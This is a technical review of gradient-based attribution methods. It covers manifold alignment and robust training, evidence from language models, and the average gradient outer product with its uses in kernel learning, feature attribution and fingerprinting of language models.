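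On the digits, a ranking of pixels based only on the tangent space, without any classifier, did better in the ROAR test than every attribution method. A good score on that test can therefore come entirely from knowledge of the data.

Bordt and colleagues agree that alignment with the data manifold isn't sufficient, since a random tangent direction looks structured but has no connection with the model. They still consider it necessary, and would reject attributions unrelated to the data "even if they were highly salient to the model". That requirement reflects a choice about what an explanation is for. If imperceptible noise can fool a network, the network depends on directions away from the manifold, and an engineer trying to fix that weakness needs to see them.

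### What robust training removes

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explained why robust training would turn gradients towards the manifold. When random noise with a small standard deviation σ is added to an image, the squared change in the network's output f averages σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, the average is σ²‖∇_off f‖², where ∇_off f is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. The second average divided by the first is the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. For small noise, a network therefore reacts much less to off-manifold noise than to noise in all directions exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

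The usual penalties treat all directions alike, so they don't explain why training would remove only the off-manifold part of the gradient. In the earlier example, where two inputs are always equal in real data, a third model, (x₁ + x₂)/2, also agrees with the others on every real example.

| Model | Gradient | Squared length | Share off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | (101, −100) | 20,201 | over 99.99% |
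| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | ½ | 0% |

A penalty on the gradient favors a model that is sensitive only to changes along the data manifold, because removing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't worsen predictions on real data. Any further reduction in the gradient would have to come from the on-manifold part, which the model needs for its predictions.

Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing amounts of three kinds of robust training. With little or none, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. With more, their sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while their sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Eventually both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The classifiers' gradients most resembled those of a separate image-generating model when the classifiers were moderately robust and still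 accurate.

This probably explains much of the improvement in DiffROAR. If most of an ordinary gradient points off the manifold, many pixels get large values unrelated to how real images differ. Removing that part raises the informative pixels in the ranking.

Srinivas and colleagues go further, claiming that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the "signal" and are zero on any "distractor", a part of the input statistically independent of the class. This is too broad as stated. In the fruit example, the bowl's weight is independent of the fruit's, but the best model subtracts the bowl's weight and so has a large gradient on it. The claim needs another condition, such as independence between signal and distractor within each class. That condition plausibly holds in their test, where they added a letter "A" to images of digits. Even the ordinary network reacted less to noise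 on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

Robust networks may still be far from representing images as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network assigns to a class. Even for the most robust models, the overlap was only slightly above chance. The comparison covers every input the network classifies as, say, a dog, including inputs no camera would produce, so it doesn't contradict the results for gradients at real images. But it suggests that a robust network's gradients could make much less sense away from real images.

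### Cleaner maps from less accurate networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps change less when they added noise to an image, but more relative to the change in the logits. In the simplest case, a single unit H(w·x), the gradient changes by at most the largest curvature of H, times ‖w‖², times the distance between the two inputs. They therefore tried to make the network smoother by inserting a filter after its first block of layers. The filter blurs the feature maps and adds the result to the originals.

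The table gives results for plain gradients on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the map is. "Instability" is the change in the map relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. Higher is better for ROAD, the removal test of Rong and colleagues.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini | Instability | ROAD |
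|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothing, adversarial and blurred | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and blurred | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
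| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and blurred | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but never all of it, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. It also greatly reduced accuracy, particularly on ImageNette, where the blurred network made about nine times as many mistakes as the ordinary one.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 with blurring. The blurred network's map was the one 58% of the students found easiest to understand, while 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

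On the same two datasets, adversarial training had lowered accuracy by about ten points and changed the ROAD scores by −0.01 and +0.03. People judged individual images without knowing the networks' accuracy, and their trust rose by a full point even though there was little evidence that the maps were more faithful. Their ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether a gradient describes its model.

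### A better description or a different model

These results may mean that robust training makes the gradient a better description of what the network depends on, or that it produces a different network whose gradients happen to look better.

A sound mechanism supports the first reading. A smoother function keeps roughly the same slope over a longer distance, so its gradient predicts the effect of larger changes more accurately. Robust training can therefore bring the answers to the first section's nudge and replacement questions closer together, regardless of how the gradient maps look.

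It is hard to confirm by removing pixels that a robust network's gradients identify which ones it can do without, because such a network may withstand the loss of almost any of them. To address this, Srinivas and Fleuret ran a second test, in which they used the gradients of each of their four CIFAR-100 networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input images. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did.

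This result is evidence against treating a clean gradient as a description of one particular network. The other networks' gradients contain no information about the ordinary network's weights, so they must have succeeded because all the networks depend on similar parts of the images. Much of what robust training adds to a gradient therefore seems to be accurate information about the data. If two networks rely on different cues, using the cleaner map from one to explain the other would be misleading.

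The noisy gradient of an ordinary network correctly describes the network's local sensitivity, and retraining removes the noise by removing that sensitivity. An auditor examining a deployed model can't use retraining to clean up the gradient, because the retrained model may have dropped the cue the auditor was looking for, just as the L1 penalty dropped the second input in the example above.

A developer who hasn't yet chosen a model could decide to give up some accuracy for interpretable gradients. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on CIFAR-10. Some designs aim to give gradients a definite meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks whose output can never change faster than their input, trained with a loss based on optimal transport. Their gradients point towards the nearest real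 example of another class.

### Little evidence from language models

There is little comparable work on language models. No one appears to have repeated the score-matching experiment on a large language model's token embeddings, or tested whether robust training makes such a model's embedding gradients better at identifying influential tokens.

The manifold account is also hard to apply to token embeddings. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, this number grows in proportion to the distance raised to the power d. In GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, they found tokens where the growth rate changed abruptly, so the embeddings there either don't form a smooth surface or form a very sharply curved one. Near these tokens, it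 is unclear which directions would count as "along the manifold".

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricted adversarial changes to directions that point from one word's embedding towards another's. Training with these changes maintained or improved accuracy on tasks such as sentiment classification, and the restriction made the changes readable. Much of that readability comes from the restriction itself, so the result doesn't show that the model's unrestricted gradients became more meaningful.

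Two 2023 studies of text classifiers reached different results on whether training for robustness makes attributions more faithful. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* combined a penalty on input gradients with a form of adversarial training, and reported more faithful attributions on six datasets. It also trained the model's attention to follow the attributions, so the improvement is hard to credit to robustness alone. *Robust Infidelity* found that adversarial training did not always raise the faithfulness scores of BERT and RoBERTa. It explains differences between the two models' scores by how each model reacts to repeated masking, rather than by how interpretable it is.

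The closest parallel to the image results comes from Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They trained the text encoder of CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space, to give nearly the same output when one character of a caption changes. They then tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their encodings, starting from random tokens and using gradients to improve them. The table shows the percentage of each caption's words that appeared in the reconstruction, in any order.

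| Encoder | Original | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 33.5% | 49.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 54.8% |

In the "dog" and "horse" experiments, following gradients from one prompt led to embeddings that matched no sensible words. Here, gradients led to many of the right words even in the original encoders, probably because a whole encoding restricts the input far more than a single prediction does. Robust training increased the number of right words by about a third on average, but word order remained poor. The test measures where a long search ends, so it doesn't show whether a single gradient, computed at a real caption, would correctly identify which of the caption's words the encoder depends on.

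## Gradients pooled over many inputs

Pooling the gradients from many inputs can show what a network responds to across a dataset, including features that the gradient at one input does not reveal. Unlike retraining a network to make its gradients cleaner, pooling leaves the network unchanged.

### The average gradient outer product

A plain average of gradients is a poor summary, because positive and negative slopes cancel. The average gradient outer product avoids this. For inputs x_1 to x_n, it is the matrix

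M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope for one coordinate. Each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two coordinates' slopes, so it is positive if the two slopes tend to have the same sign.

For any direction z of length 1,

zᵀMz = (1/n) Σ_i (∇f(x_i) · z)²

which is the mean squared slope along z. As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, the leading eigenvector of M is the direction that makes this largest. An eigenvalue of zero means that the function has no slope in that direction at any of the inputs.

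The function f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², with x₁ and x₂ independent and standard normal, has gradient 2(x₁ + x₂) times (1, 1). The gradient is zero wherever x₁ = −x₂, so at (1, −1) neither input seems to matter, although raising either by 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. The average gradient is also zero, because x₁ + x₂ averages zero. But the outer product at each input is 4(x₁ + x₂)² times the all-ones matrix, and (x₁ + x₂)² averages 2, so the average outer product M is 8 times the all-ones matrix. Its eigenvalue is 16 for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), which correctly shows that the function depends only on the sum.

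The off-diagonal entries are needed here to tell whether any direction stands out. The function √2(x₁² + x₂²) has the same diagonal entries, 8 and 8, but its off-diagonal entries are zero, so no direction stands out.

In this example, a single gradient at almost any other input would also have pointed along (1, 1). Pooling matters more when the output depends on several directions, because each gradient is only one vector. If f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r independent rows, every gradient is a combination of those rows. Recovering them all takes at least r gradients.

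### Pooled gradients and learned weights

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; a version appeared in *Science* in 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed that this matrix describes how networks learn. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, WᵀW determines how much the layer stretches each input direction, since the squared length of Wx is xᵀWᵀWx. They claimed that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to M, and that the same holds for later layers, with gradients taken at each layer's own input. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess).

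In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation between the two first-layer matrices ranged from 0.970 for spotting neckties to 0.998 for spotting smiles. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tabular tasks, the researchers first subtracted each layer's initial weights to focus the comparison on what training had changed.

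Some of this agreement is built in. If the network is f(x) = g(Wx), the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, and therefore

M = WᵀQW

where Q is the average outer product of ∇g. If the later layers are equally sensitive in all directions, Q is a multiple of the identity matrix and M is proportional to WᵀW, whatever W contains. The main theorem by Radhakrishnan and colleagues covers a case like this, with an arbitrary first layer followed by infinitely wide layers of random weights. Tansley and colleagues plot an example with five linear layers, in which the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the fifth root of M was already 0.915 before training. Training raised it to 1.000.

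A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy provides better evidence that M reflects something learned. The diagonal of M was unexpectedly large around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eye region highlighted by M, it fell by 27.22%, to just above chance. Nobody had planted this cue, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that single-image maps couldn't conclusively reveal a signal the tester didn't know about. This is only one case, though, and the map could show the eyes only because they occupy about the same pixels in every photograph.

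### Where the proposed law holds

For networks made up of L linear layers, Tansley and colleagues proved that WᵀW = M^(1/L) exactly. The result assumes idealised training that starts with weights balanced between layers. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it also holds in the long run from other starting weights.

The law can fail for nonlinear networks even when they fit the data perfectly. Their counterexample is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. The first-layer weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW is too, while M has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of ¼. The eigenvalues of M are ¾ and ¼, so no positive power of M is proportional to the identity. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.89, so a high similarity doesn't show that the law holds. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an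 output weight of zero makes the law hold exactly without changing the function. This is possible because M depends only on the function and the inputs, while WᵀW can differ between networks that compute the same function.

Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, considers a weaker condition, that the two matrices share eigenvectors. He finds that even this depends on the layer and the directions compared, and isn't a universal result of training.

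Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with an identity. Suppose training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, so that the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives, for the first layer,

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i x_iᵀ

where ∇ℓ_i is the input gradient of the error on training example i. The diagonal of the right-hand side contains each coordinate's Gradient × Input score for the error, added up over the training set and rescaled. For a fully connected network at convergence, these totals therefore give the exact squared size of the weights on each input. The identity says nothing about whether the score is right for any single example.

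### Using pooled gradients to learn

If pooled gradients contain real information about a task, a learning algorithm should be able to use it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with kernel machines, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples and normally use a fixed measure of similarity. Their Recursive Feature Machine works as follows:

1. Fit a kernel machine in which the distance between x and z is √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), starting with M as the identity matrix.
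2. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor and make it the new M.
3. Repeat.

The second step stretches the directions that affected the predictions and shrinks the others. On the 121 tabular tasks, average accuracy was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same type of kernel without the updates and 79.37% for neural networks. In another test, the colour of a small star in the corner of a photograph indicated whether it showed a plane or a truck. After the first fit, the model classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of new ones. Repeating the steps raised this to 100%, as M became concentrated on the star. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found that the algorithm also learns modular arithmetic and, like neural networks, fits the training data some time before it generalises.

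*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the algorithm to language models and uses eigenvectors of M as directions that represent concepts. The gradients come from a separate predictor trained on the model's internal activations, so they aren't gradients on input embeddings.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the first round can find the right directions while its predictions are still poor. They study targets of the form h(Ux), where h is a polynomial and each of the d inputs is 1 or −1. Accurate prediction of a degree-four polynomial takes on the order of d⁴ examples. But if the linear part of the target already involves every relevant direction, somewhat more than d examples are enough for M to recover those directions. (The proof also requires that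 no single input dominates them.)

One test target is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is a hidden combination of 100 inputs. The linear and quartic parts contribute about equally to its variance. A predictor that has learned only the linear part leaves about half the variance unexplained, yet its gradients already point along the hidden combination. Without the linear part, the theorem would require more examples.

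### Faults that survive pooling

Squaring the slopes stops positive and negative values from cancelling, including those due to noise. Tansley and colleagues give the function cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 10, the first term stays within 0.1 of zero, so the function is almost the same as x₂. But its slope in x₁ reaches 10, and for x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the diagonal of M is 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The leading eigenvector therefore points along x₁, the direction of a small ripple that SmoothGrad's signed average would remove.

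Pooling also can't correct an error that is the same at every input. For the earlier model x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂), M contains only the misleading direction (101, −100). The fruit-weighing model's gradient on the bowl likewise stays large after pooling.

Pooled gradients can also miss something a network has learned if the pooled inputs seldom involve it. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a small network on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0), where the target's slopes for x₃ and x₄ are zero. The network learned both products from the rare inputs, and most of its weight went to x₃ and x₄. But x₁ and x₂ dominated M, and M's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068.

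### The whole function and the single prediction

A matrix averaged over a dataset describes the function as a whole, so it can't explain why one input got its output. Katakam (2026) illustrates this in *AGOP as Explanation* with 8 × 8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The table gives the overlap between each map and the shape, where 1 is perfect. In the first task, the shape multiplies the background brightness at a fixed place. In the second, the shape's position and rotation vary between images.

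| Method | Fixed shape | Moving shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| Diagonal of M, the same map for every image | 0.337 | 0.080 |

The pooled map was best when the shape stayed in one place and almost useless when it moved. Text resembles the task with the moving shape, because important words have no fixed position.

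Katakam also multiplied each image's gradient by the square root of M's diagonal, and reports that this beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects. But this method scored 0.129, and random maps scored 0.130.

### Filtering one input's gradient

A second method brings the whole matrix to bear on a single prediction. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, computes the score

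score_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · (M_K g)_j

where g is the gradient at the input, x̄ is the average training input, and M_K is M without the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 1% of the largest. The final scores are absolute values, rescaled to add up to 1.

The benchmark has three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the class. The features' true scores come from applying Gradient × Input to the formula that generated the labels. This makes them ground truth about the data, but it also favours gradient methods. The table shows the rank correlation with the true scores (higher is better) and the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features (lower is better).

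| Method | Correlation: linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions | Irrelevant share: linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
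| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

The features were standardised, so the average input is close to zero and the filter is almost the only difference between the first and last rows. Katakam credits the removal of noisy directions for the low share on irrelevant features. That is plausible for the linear task, where the filter kept two of 20 directions in the main run. In the interaction task it kept 19, so most of the gain there must come from M weighting each direction by its eigenvalue.

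AGOP-IxG didn't do best on every test. LIME was better than AGOP-IxG at picking out the most important features in the linear task (0.915 against 0.895), and SHAP beat AGOP-IxG by 0.001 in the sparse task. On two real datasets, the five methods scored similarly on ROAR. AGOP-IxG came last on the dataset about people's incomes and third on the one about credit card defaults.

The formula also suggests a failure that the averages would hide. Written out,

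Mg = (1/n) Σ_i (g_i · g) g_i

so the filter replaces an input's gradient with a blend of the training gradients, in which those with a large dot product with it count most. Suppose 999 training inputs have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). The second direction's eigenvalue is about a thousandth of the first's, so the filter discards it. The unusual input then gets a score of zero for the only feature its output responds to. In a credit model, this could be the applicant whose rejection most needs explaining.

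### Fingerprints of language models

In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) pooled gradient scores on token embeddings to compare 239 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and computed the Gradient × Input score of every question token for the log-probability of every answer option. Models split text differently, so the researchers converted token scores to word scores. They joined each model's scores into one list of roughly 100,000 numbers and compressed it to 256 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves distances.

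These lists contain a good deal of information about the models. A classifier used them to predict whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. It was 86.7% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the best alternative and 72.1% for a method based on the models' log-likelihoods. Each test set had only 27 pairs, so the lead over the best alternative is between one and two pairs. The lists also predicted how models would rank on five public benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. Removing the questions that came from the target benchmark changed these correlations by at most 0.024. Distances between models measured on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.72 with those measured on the other half.

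Gradient × Input scores on embeddings therefore can't be mere noise, even though they often explain single predictions badly. However, ABLE's success doesn't show that they identify the words a model relied on. If someone shuffled the scores among the words in the same way for every model, the explanations would become nonsense, but the distances between the full lists of scores wouldn't change, so the comparisons would work as well as before. Consistent errors can even help the comparisons, since related models with similar normalisation layers would distort their scores in similar ways.

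The gradients may not be essential either. In a smaller test on eight models from the Llama-2 family, the researchers deleted words and measured how much each answer's log-probability changed. These scores also separated related models from independent ones. The researchers caution that similar scores don't prove that one model derives from another, because similar training data or architecture could also produce similar scores.
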